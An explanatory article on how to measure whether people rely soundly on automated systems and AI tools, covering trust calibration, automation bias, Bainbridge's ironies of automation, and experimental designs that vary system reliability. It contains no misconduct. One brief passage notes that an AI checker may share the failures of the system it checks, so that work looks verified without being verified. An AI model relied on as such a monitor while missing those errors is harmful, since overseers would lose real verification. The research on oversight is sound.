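# Measuring whether people rely soundly on automated systems, and whether they can still check them

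## Why agreement with a reliable system says little about the reviewer

Automation is technology that takes over part of a task from a person by selecting data, making decisions or controlling a process. Examples include autopilots and programs that read mammograms or draft contracts. Such systems make mistakes, so the organisations that install them usually have a person oversee them. A pilot watches the autopilot, a radiologist confirms the program's finding, and a lawyer reads the draft before it goes out. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have asked how well people do this job. The question now also applies to ordinary office work, where people use assistants built on artificial intelligence (AI).

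A reviewer who accepts an output may have checked it, or may have skipped the check on good evidence that the system is nearly always right about cases of that kind. Others accept out of habit and would have accepted almost anything. The visible act, a click or a signature, is the same in all three cases, and much of the research is an attempt to tell them apart.

### Reliability, trust and reliance

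*Reliability* is how often a system's output is correct on a stated kind of case. A translation program may get 99 percent of routine letters right and 70 percent of contracts, so a single figure for both would mislead anyone who translates contracts.

*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, for instance by sending the translated letter. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines *trust* as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In its account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't, because an operator who trusts a system may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

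Researchers can measure trust with a short questionnaire, but trust should not be used as a substitute for reliance, according to 2021 slides from the National Academies, because the correlation between the two, though positive, is often low. In an experiment described in *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Skitka had students fly a simulated aircraft with a monitoring aid that gave correct directives 94 percent of the time. The students put the figure at about 82 percent, so on a questionnaire they would have seemed slightly too suspicious of the aid. Yet they followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, even though instruments that they knew to be accurate contradicted each one.

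Lee and See define *calibration* as "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities". Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, replaces trust with confidence, so a lawyer is well calibrated when their confidence in a tool matches what the tool can do. This definition is easier to test because an experimenter can ask a lawyer how many of a tool's next hundred citations will be right, then count how many are.

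However, trust can be calibrated on average and still be misplaced in particular cases. Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. The user of the translation program might judge its overall accuracy correctly and still trust its translations of contracts far too much.

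### How reliance goes wrong

In 1997 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley introduced the field's terms for two opposite failures. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much. In a standard example, the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers.

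Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and the arithmetic behind this is worth a moment. Suppose that a fault occurs in one hour out of every 1,000, and that an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1 percent of the healthy hours. The alarm will then sound falsely about ten times for each real fault. An operator who has run to ten false alarms may well ignore the eleventh. Designers invite this when they set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is. (The same paper has a third term, *abuse*, for managers and designers who automate functions with little thought for the work that remains to people.)

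Misuse can come about through complacency or automation bias. *Complacency* is a lapse in watching, as when an operator with a demanding manual task stops looking at the gauge that the automation is supposed to monitor. *Automation bias* is a shortcut in deciding, in which a person relies on the system's signal, or the absence of one, instead of looking at the evidence. It can lead to a *commission error*, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because an automated checklist named it as the one on fire. It can also lead to an *omission error*, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning, as when a pilot leaves a drift in altitude uncorrected because no alert has sounded. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports complacency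 and automation bias in both experts and novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

The pilot with the healthy engine may never have looked at the engine's own instruments, or may have looked, seen normal readings, and deferred to the checklist anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls the failure to look weak automation bias and the deference strong automation bias. It describes the weak form as something like negligence and the strong form as a surrender of judgement. The distinction matters for test design because a record of which instruments a pilot consulted would reveal the weak form but not the strong one.

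Recent experiments with AI assistants mostly use the plainer terms *overreliance* and *underreliance*. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 such studies, give the usual definitions, in which overreliance is accepting incorrect advice and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Both are measured by counting single decisions. The older literature uses "overreliance" differently. Parasuraman and Riley meant something closer to a way of working, which could lead to failures of monitoring even though most of the decisions made under it turned out well.

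### Bainbridge's irony

In most of these failures, the person could have caught the error but did not. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised the possibility that automation itself removes the ability to catch errors. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, where a computer ran the plant and an operator stood by for emergencies. She observed that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible, yet leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. That usually includes taking over when the machine fails.

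Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and they lose that skill without practice. An experienced operator changes the level of a process in a few actions, and the output moves smoothly to its new value, while a novice overshoots and sets it oscillating. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a computer do the work may have become a novice again. Operators' knowledge also fades, because people best remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, and the work then calls for more than average skill.

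Bainbridge also suspected that the first generation of automated plants made human monitoring look better than it was. Former manual operators were monitoring these plants, and the automated systems were, in her phrase, "riding on their skills". Later operators could not be expected to have those skills, because automation takes away the practice they depend on. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

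Bainbridge's argument about monitoring does not depend on anyone losing a skill. Suppose a firm installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for certain decisions. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", because the monitor can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable in some general way. A reviewer may therefore be unable to check a system either because their skill has faded or because they never had it.

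Bainbridge reasoned from what psychologists then knew about skill and attention, and later researchers had to measure how much ability people lose. Her argument now also applies to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own and occasionally stop to ask for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and describe users who approve so many of these requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

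### Three reviewers and 1,000 outputs

A hypothetical example shows why the problem is hard to see in ordinary records. A system produces 1,000 outputs, 950 correct and 50 wrong, and three people each review all 1,000.

The accept-all reviewer accepts all 1,000 outputs, including the 50 that are wrong. The checking reviewer examines the outputs with limited skill, catching 25 of the 50 errors and also rejecting 19 correct outputs, for a total of 44 rejections and 956 acceptances. The random reviewer has noticed that colleagues reject about 44 outputs in a thousand, and rejects 44 at random without reading any of them. Since one output in twenty is wrong, about two of those 44 will be errors.

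| | Accept-all reviewer | Checking reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted | 1,000 | 956 | 956 |
| Outputs rejected | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 25 | about 2 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 0 | 19 | about 42 |
| Errors let through | 50 | 25 | about 48 |

The checking reviewer and the random reviewer both agree with the system 95.6 percent of the time. The checking reviewer has halved the number of errors, while the random reviewer has let nearly all of them through and also rejected about 42 good outputs. The agreement rate cannot distinguish the two, however long the study. They differ in *discrimination*, the ability to tell the system's correct outputs from its wrong ones case by case. Measuring it requires counting acceptances of correct output and rejections of wrong output separately, as *From Process to Evidence* recommends for legal tools. Several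 formal scores build on those two counts.

Researchers have nevertheless often used agreement as a measure. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, note that studies have used how often a user follows an AI's predictions to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although the two are different. Raees and Papangelis object that agreement does not show how the advice affected the user, who might have reached the same answer alone. They add that people who accept all of a highly accurate system's advice will score well even though they are merely complying with it.

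The problem gets worse as the system improves. Suppose the system now produces 990 correct outputs in 1,000, while the checking reviewer still catches half of the errors and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the correct outputs. This reviewer now catches 5 errors, rejects about 20 correct outputs and accepts 975. That is 25 fewer than the accept-all reviewer accepts, compared with 44 fewer under the weaker system. The accuracy of the accepted work also converges. With the weaker system, 97.4 percent of the outputs the checking reviewer accepted were correct, against 95 percent for the accept-all reviewer. With the better system, the figures are 99.5 and 99 percent. If only one output in 1,000 is wrong, a batch of that size contains just one error that could distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one, and the careless reviewer could catch it by luck.

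Most workplaces could not complete the table. An employer's log records acceptances and rejections, which fill the first two rows, but the other three require someone who knows which outputs were correct. Calibration has the same requirement because, as Benk and Sokol stress, one cannot compare trust with a system's real merits without an independent way to tell when the system is right. That is easy enough for the shortest route between two towns, but it is difficult for much of the advice that people now take from AI, and for some of that advice there may be no correct answer.

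Even a complete table would not show why the accept-all reviewer accepted everything. The reviewer may have read a well-run trial of the system, concluded that its errors were rare and easy to correct, and chosen to spend the day on other work. That would be *sound reliance*, acceptance that rests on a check of the output or on good evidence about the system's reliability. Or the reviewer may have clicked from habit and would have kept clicking even if the system had been wrong half the time, which is *blind acceptance*. The table also would not show the reviewer's skill. Asked to find the 50 errors, the reviewer might find 40 or none, and if Bainbridge was right, that number may fall from year to year while the acceptance rate stays at 100 percent. Interpreting a reviewer's agreement therefore requires knowing both whether the acceptance was sound and whether the reviewer could have caught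 an error.

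## Deciding what sound reliance would be for a given reviewer

Before saying that a reviewer relied on a system too much, a researcher has to say how much reliance would have been right. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, repeats a warning against drawing conclusions from measures of reliance that lack such a benchmark. In 10 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, experimenters graded people on whether they followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. Researchers commonly apply this standard without defining it.

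The choice of standard matters because the same behaviour can meet one and fail another. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) separates two standards that other researchers had often treated as one.

### Grading by outcome

*Outcome-graded reliance* is appropriate if the reviewer accepts an output that turns out to be correct or rejects one that turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply this standard until the outcome is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly. They also object that identical decisions can be graded differently. Suppose two people with the same details apply for a loan, the system predicts that both will repay, and the loan officer accepts both predictions. If one repays and the other defaults, then by this standard the officer relied appropriately in the first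 case and inappropriately in the second.

In another of their examples, a person who is right 60 percent of the time is unsure of an answer, and the system has been right 99.999 percent of the time. The person should obviously defer. But the system will be wrong in about one in 100,000 cases, and a person who defers in such a case will count as having over-relied.

Outcome grading can also miss large differences in results. Suppose Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Working alone, Avery is right 80 percent of the time and Blake 50 percent. Their AI system is right only 10 percent of the time, but its explanations let both of them see whether an answer is correct. Each accepts the correct answers and works out the rest alone. Avery is then right 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82 percent, of the time, and Blake 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50, or 55 percent. Outcome grading rates their reliance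 as equally appropriate, because rejecting a wrong answer counts as proper even when Blake replaces it with another wrong answer.

These objections apply more to judgments of single decisions than to rates. An experimenter who knows the right answers can count how many of a hundred wrong outputs a reviewer accepted, and the count is informative even if no single acceptance was foolish. The loan problem arises only where the available facts leave the outcome open, as they do in predicting who will default. It does not arise with a made-up citation, which is already made up when the reviewer sees it. But grading by outcome does not give most reviewers a policy they could follow, because accepting every correct output and rejecting every wrong one requires telling them apart perfectly.

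### Grading by strategy

*Strategy-graded reliance*, which Fok and Weld prefer, is appropriate if the reviewer accepts the system's output when the system can be expected to do better than the reviewer, and rejects it otherwise. By this standard, the person who deferred to the 99.999 percent system relied on it appropriately, even if its output turned out to be wrong.

Whether reliance is sound depends on what the reviewer knows. A reviewer who knows only their own track record and the system's should always side with whichever is better, and the team can then never do better than that party alone. Knowing more about the case can help. For example, a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow, so an experienced photographer overrides it there. The recommendation itself can also help, since a reviewer who knows that a system very rarely gives false positives can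 accept its positives and carefully check only its negatives. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation rarely helps further unless it lets the reviewer verify the answer.

However, comparing the system with the person leaves out the option of letting the system do the work and then checking it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a formula that includes it. Let *a* be the chance that the system is right, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer detects, and *h* the chance that the reviewer gets the task right when redoing it. The final answer is then right with probability *a* + (1 − *a*) × *d* × *h*. In their illustrative figures, the system is right 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent, so on a straight comparison the worker should ignore the system. But a worker who hands over the task and catches half of the errors will be right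 78 percent of the time. (The formula assumes that the worker never rejects a correct output, which flatters checking a little.)

Someone also has to decide whose payoffs count. In the same model, a worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Accepting everything unread lowers the success rate from 75 to 65 percent, which lowers the worker's average payoff by 1.4 units. If doing the task by hand takes 2.5 units of effort, the worker is still better off. The employer gains 14 units from a success and loses 12 from a failure, so the same change lowers the employer's average payoff by 2.6 units, and the effort saved is worth only 0.75 to them. A worker who is too bad at checking to justify the effort will rationally accept everything, and the employer will be worse off.

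Sound reliance may also depend on the user's purpose. In an experiment reported in *Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring reliance, some participants relied heavily on an AI tool and still scored well on questions that tested their understanding. The paper suggests a different standard for people who use a tool to learn, since high reliance is often still appropriate for them.

### When it is right not to check

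Under strategy grading, never checking can be the right strategy, and Lijo (2026) works out when in *Counting the Bandages*. Suppose that a reviewer who reads a draft takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, that repairing it takes ten minutes, and that an error nobody catches wastes 600 minutes later. A minute of checking then has roughly a one in five chance of finding an error that is there, and finding it saves 590 minutes. That minute saves more time than it takes only if more than about one draft in 118, or 0.85 percent, contains an error. Below that rate, the reviewer should accept the draft unread.

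When errors are common enough to justify checking, the model can be used to calculate how much checking is best. If 5 percent of drafts contain an error, the best policy is to spend about nine minutes checking each one, which leaves errors in 0.85 percent of drafts. Including checking, repairs and later damage, this takes about 14 minutes per draft, compared with 30 if the reviewer accepts every draft unread. A reviewer who believed the error rate was ten times lower, at 0.5 percent, would stop checking. That would be sensible if the belief were true, but with a true rate of 5 percent it would more than double the time lost per draft.

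A reviewer who never checks needs good evidence that the error rate is low enough. In Lijo's example, being 95 percent confident that the rate is below the threshold requires auditing 352 drafts of the same kind and finding no errors in any of them.

Similarly, the American Bar Association's ethics guidance allows lawyers to verify less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. The difficulty is knowing what the testing covered. *From Process to Evidence* gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now uses it to draft arguments from a larger set of long ones. Her good experience with the summaries is weak evidence that the drafts will be reliable. Even on the same task, the evidence can go out of date, because an AI model's performance may change while its version name stays the same.

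Strategy grading has another gap that matters more for measurement. When the system is excellent, a reviewer who accepts its output from habit gets the same good grade as one who studied 352 audits first.

### Why the acceptance rate should not match the reliability

Calibration is a match between trust and capability, but it is usually a mistake for a reviewer to accept 90 percent of the output of a system that is right 90 percent of the time. Suppose the reviewer is right half the time when working alone and cannot tell the system's good outputs from its bad ones. Accepting everything gives 90 percent accuracy. Accepting a random 90 percent of the outputs and answering the rest alone gives 86 percent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). This reviewer should never reject anything, because each rejection swaps an answer with a 90 percent chance of being right for one with a 50 percent chance.

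Rejecting output improves accuracy only if the reviewer can pick out cases in which the system is more likely to be wrong than they are. Suppose that a tenth of the cases are handwritten forms, and that the system gets 30 percent of those right and about 97 percent of the rest, for an average of 90 percent. A reviewer who rejects the output for all the handwritten forms and no others, and gets about half of those forms right, raises the total to 92 percent. This is six points better than the reviewer who rejected at random, though both accept 90 percent of the output. Decision-theoretic scores apply this idea by comparing people with the best policy they could have followed given the information they had.

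### Solving, checking and judging the source

How well a reviewer can spot errors depends on whether they could have done the task themselves, could only have checked an answer, or could have done neither.

Reviewers who can do the task can check the system's answer by reconstructing it, which means working it out without the system and comparing the two. For example, an accountant can recompute a tax return. Reconstruction is the most general way to find errors, but it saves no time, so accountants who use tax software will reconstruct only some of its work.

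Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Fok and Weld's main example, taken from an experiment, is the task of saying whether a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. If the system only answers "yes", a person has to solve the maze to verify the answer. If it also draws a path, the person can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. For the many problems that computer scientists call NP-complete, the time needed to find a solution probably grows extremely fast with the size of the problem, but a proposed solution can be confirmed quickly. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, gives the example of an eigenvector, a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line. A student who has no idea how to find one can still check a proposed vector by multiplying the matrix by it. If the matrix has rows (2, 1)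 and (1, 2) and the vector is (1, 1), the product is (3, 3), which is three times the vector, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector.

A quick check can often confirm an answer or refute it, but not both. Suppose a system says that a maze has a way out and gives a path. If the path is legal, the answer is right. If the path runs through a wall, the answer may still be right, because the maze may have another way out, and the reviewer has to solve the maze to find out. Other checks can expose a wrong answer but can't confirm a right one. For example, a reviewer can reject a probability of 1.3 immediately, but would need a different check to confirm a probability of 0.3.

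A small change to the question can also make a check much less useful. Suppose the maze has three exits and the task is to say which is closest. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the path to the recommended exit would no longer help people much, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help.

The same person may therefore be able to check for one kind of error and not for another. A lawyer can look up every case a draft cites, but if the draft leaves out a controlling case, nothing in it shows that the case is missing. *From Process to Evidence* concludes that the only way to find the missing case is to redo the research. Researchers who say a reviewer can check a system should specify which errors the reviewer can check for.

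Checking also takes knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that a path can't cross a wall can't check a solution to a maze. *Ascertaining Learning* goes too far in arguing that no easy check exists for exactly the tasks on which AI is most useful, such as unfamiliar problems and research-level argument, and that verifying these takes full competence. A computer program can check a research-level proof if someone has written it in a formal language, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. No such program exists for a business plan or a diagnosis.

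### Relying on experts one cannot check

People who can neither produce an answer nor check it can only judge its source. Most people are in this position with their doctor, and philosophers have long asked whether relying on someone this way can be rational.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that it can be rational to believe a claim on an expert's authority. The layperson has not carried out the inquiry behind the claim and may never be able to. They cannot judge the evidence and may not even understand it, but they can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. The layperson's reasons are evidence about the expert and do nothing to establish the claim. Hardwig argues that a complex culture contains far more relevant knowledge than one person could verify, so if believing on authority were irrational, people would become less rational as their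 culture learned more. Scientists depend on authority too. One of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson may raise objections but has to let the expert judge them. A layperson may, however, refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. When the experts disagree and there is no way to rank them, the layperson should suspend belief if possible.

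For Hardwig, the reason to defer is that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry. It is hard to say the same of an AI system, whose answer may not rest on anything that a reviewer would recognise as an inquiry. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, offers grounds that carry over more easily. Goldman disliked Hardwig's description of a layperson's trust as blind, and asked what evidence a novice could have for believing one expert over another. The paper lists five sources:

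- the arguments that the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

The arguments are hard for a novice to use. Many of the claims in them are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. A novice can notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not, but skilled debaters can give the same impression through polish alone. (People who judge an AI system by how well it writes run the same risk.)

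Goldman thinks that track records may be the best source of evidence. Novices can use them even when they couldn't judge an answer at the time it was given, because a claim can be esoteric at one time and plain to everyone at another. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a car owner who could not have named the fault can tell that the car now runs. If someone is repeatedly right about such things, and the questions have too many possible answers for lucky guesses, a novice can infer that the person knows something, without learning what it is.

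Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally get an expert's track record. A juror, for example, cannot investigate an expert witness. A reviewer of an automated system may be better placed, because an organisation can run the system on thousands of cases whose answers it already knows. When the right answer never becomes clear, as with much advice about strategy or policy, neither the juror nor the reviewer has a record to consult.

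*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 paper, describes two broad ways to decide whom to believe when experts disagree: assess the issue oneself, or assess the experts. It calls the first extremely unpromising for a novice, because training gives experts such an advantage. If an answer is easy to check, though, a novice can assess it directly without the expertise to produce it.

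### Two tests of blind acceptance

Goldman's treatment of agreement also helps define blind acceptance. When a second expert agrees with a first expert's claim, a novice has more reason to believe it only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman calls someone who is equally likely to agree either way a *non-discriminating reflector*. One example is a guru's devoted follower, whose agreement gives the novice no further reason to believe the guru's claim, however reliable the guru is.

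If the system is the first expert and the reviewer is the second, the test is whether the reviewer would have rejected this output had it been wrong. Of the three reviewers in the earlier example, only the checking reviewer accepted correct outputs at a higher rate than wrong ones (98 percent against 50). The other two were non-discriminating reflectors of the system, so their approval gave no extra reason to think an output was correct.

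The same reasoning applies when the reviewer is another AI system. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that an AI checker may have the same failure modes as the system it checks. The share of work that appears verified can then hold steady while the share that is actually verified falls.

Anyone who can judge only the source, like Hardwig's layperson, fails this test, because they would have accepted the same answer even if it had been wrong. But failing it can't be enough to make acceptance blind, or nearly everyone who takes a prescribed medicine would be accepting it blindly. So we need a second test, which is whether the reviewer would have relied on the system less if it had been worse.

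To pass this test, a reviewer needs evidence that would have looked different if the system had been worse, and must be willing to act on the difference. A reviewer who accepts everything after reading a well-run trial can pass, because a bad system would have done badly in the trial and the reviewer would then have started checking. One who read only the vendor's brochure probably fails, because the vendor would have praised a bad system too. Even published research can have this weakness. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reviewer who accepts from habit fails however good the available evidence is, because they would not have acted on it.

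A reviewer can respond to evidence and still go wrong if the evidence is false. Lijo had an AI model review briefs that another AI had drafted, each with nine figures to check. When Lijo told the reviewer the drafter's true error rate, it checked more figures as the rate rose. When Lijo told it a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

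Acceptance is blind when it fails both tests. Passing one does not make it sound, because a reviewer who would have caught one error in fifty barely passes the first, and one who would have noticed a collapse in the system's reliability might have missed a slow decline. Both tests concern what a reviewer would have done in different circumstances, so an experimenter has to create those circumstances by deliberately supplying some wrong outputs and making the system more reliable for some reviewers than for others.

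## Building a test in which the system's reliability is known and varied

An experimenter who plans to supply wrong outputs has to know which outputs are wrong. In many laboratory experiments this takes no effort, because the experimenter invents the task. If participants have to find a red circle added to an aerial photograph, for example, the experimenter already knows where it is. Real tasks seldom come with known answers, and establishing them can take more effort than running the test.

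### Making the answer key

For some tasks the experimenter can get the correct answers from old cases whose outcome is now known, such as mammograms from women who did or did not turn out to have cancer. For others a mechanical check is enough, such as looking up whether a cited court case exists. Where neither is possible, the experimenter can ask several specialists to work through each case independently and then settle their disagreements. But specialists can make the same mistake, and on questions of strategy or taste they may never agree, in which case there is no reliability to measure.

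Even a few mistakes in the answer key can badly distort the results. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, the system and the key are each wrong 5 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 95 times, and the system will be right in half of those. A perfect reviewer, who rejects exactly the outputs that are really wrong, would appear to have let through half of the system's errors. The problem gets worse as the system improves. If the system is wrong only 1 percent of the time and the key still 5 percent, about 84 percent of the apparent errors are mistakes in the key. Rechecking the disagreements corrects most of this, but it misses the few cases in which both the system and the key are wrong.

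The experimenter also has to decide which errors to count, and the best guide is a sample of the system's real mistakes. A program that drafts contracts might get a date wrong, refer to a clause that doesn't exist, or leave out a warranty. If four-fifths of its errors are wrong dates, a reviewer who catches every wrong date and nothing else will have a detection rate of 80 percent. The experimenter needs to score each class of error separately, because the overall rate doesn't show that the reviewer misses every omitted warranty, which may be the more expensive mistake.

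### Why one reliability figure does not travel

Reliability needs the same treatment, because an average depends on the mix of cases. The form-reading program in the earlier example was right 90 percent of the time when one in ten forms was handwritten. In an office where four in ten are handwritten, it would be right only 70 percent of the time.

A figure for one model also doesn't hold for another, even among the best. The testing firm Artificial Analysis puts thousands of factual questions to AI models and calculates what it calls a hallucination rate. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partly correct answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. In October 2026, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4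 Argon, 11 percent for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59 percent for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

A user would notice how many of the answers the model gives are wrong. This is a slightly different measure, and it depends on how much the model knows and how readily it guesses. The table shows this error rate for three of the models, leaving out partly correct answers. The share correct for Opus 5.5 is calculated from the firm's net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

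| | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per 1,000 questions | 480 | 580 | about 650 |
| Rate of guessing when not correct | 4% | 11% | 50% |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 questions | about 21 | about 46 | about 170 |
| Share of answers given that are wrong | about 4% | about 7% | about 21% |

Opus 5.5 answers the most questions correctly and also gives by far the most wrong answers. Someone who had learned from long use of Argon that an answer is nearly always right would be in trouble after switching, although the new model knows more. (These are hard questions, and the firm removed easy ones from the current version of the test, so the error rate in everyday use should be lower.)

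The rate also depends on the model's version and settings. Carbon's rate is 11 percent at its high reasoning setting and 4 percent at the medium one. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on an earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. An experimenter therefore has to record the model, its version and its settings, keep them fixed throughout the study, and measure reliability on the cases the reviewers will see.

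### Why one level of reliability is not enough

Suppose a participant believes every automated aid is right 80 percent of the time. If the aid in the experiment has that accuracy, the participant will look perfectly calibrated. The experimenter can expose the belief only by giving the participant, or others like them, an aid that is much more or much less reliable.

Varying the aid in this way measures what Lee and See call resolution, which is easiest to understand as a slope. If an aid's reliability rises from 60 to 90 percent and users' average estimate of it rises from 75 to 80 percent, the slope is 5 points divided by 30, or one-sixth. Perfect resolution and calibration together would give a slope of one. The participant who always says 80 percent has a slope of zero. Two levels of reliability are enough to calculate a slope, but a third helps show whether people ignore small changes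 and react to large ones.

Measuring *specificity* requires further variation in the design. Lee and See distinguish *functional specificity*, whether trust follows the capability of particular functions and modes, from *temporal specificity*, whether it follows changes from moment to moment. To measure functional specificity, the experimenter needs an aid that is good at one kind of case and poor at another, and has to ask about each kind separately. A user who estimates the aid's reliability at 85 percent for both typed and handwritten forms has low functional specificity, even if 85 percent is close to the average. To measure temporal specificity, the experimenter has to vary the aid's reliability during the session. A user may adjust over several weeks to a system that has become worse and still not notice that it fails every evening when the network is busy.

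Experimenters commonly vary reliability in one of two ways. They can script the aid to give a wrong answer on, say, 12 trials out of 40. This allows exact control, but scripted errors often fall at random, whereas a real system's errors tend to cluster in certain kinds of case, where a skilled reviewer learns to look for them. Or they can run a real system on several thousand cases, sort its outputs into right and wrong, and make up batches that are 95, 80 or 60 percent right. This keeps the errors realistic, but the experimenter has to match the batches for difficulty, or the least reliable batch will also be the hardest to check.

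### What people do when reliability changes

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), found that changing a system's reliability during a test affects how well people monitor it. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, and a share that alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had a constant detection rate were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine had a changing one.

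A system at work may perform at much the same level for months, which is the condition in which people stopped watching. An experimenter who keeps changing the reliability to see whether people adapt may keep them more alert than they would be at work. It is safer to measure monitoring with separate groups, each given constant reliability, and to measure adaptation by changing the reliability within a session. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and varying the reliability made no difference. A reviewer tested with nothing else to do will therefore perform better than the same reviewer on a busy afternoon.

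Lee and Moray tracked trust from trial to trial in a 1992 experiment described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to the computer. They rated their trust after each of 60 trials over three days. A pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply at each fault. In a 1994 follow-up, Lee and Moray also measured self-confidence, and found that operators generally used the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and took manual control when they trusted themselves more.

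The 1994 finding matters for interpreting any test of reliance. Two people may have the same accurate belief about a system, yet one leaves it on and the other switches it off because they rate their own abilities differently. If the experimenter records only their reliance, this will look like a difference in trust. The experimenter can distinguish self-confidence from trust by also measuring how well each person does alone and how well they think they do.

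Yang and colleagues gave 75 participants an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew only that the aid was imperfect. They first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. Then, on each of 40 trials, they saw one of those pictures paired with a new one and chose the one they thought they had seen. They rated their confidence, saw the aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid. Their trust changed more after the aid failed than after it succeeded.

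How far trust moved also depended on things unrelated to the aid's quality. Trust fell more after a failure if the participant's final answer was also wrong, and rose more after a success if the participant had first chosen the wrong picture alone. Two users of the same aid can therefore come to trust it differently because one happened to catch its mistakes or need its help. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical patients whom a medical program wrongly judges to be at very low risk of colon cancer. One insists on an examination anyway and is saved, while the other goes without and falls ill. Few people would expect both patients to lose the same amount of trust in the program, though it made the same mistake with each.

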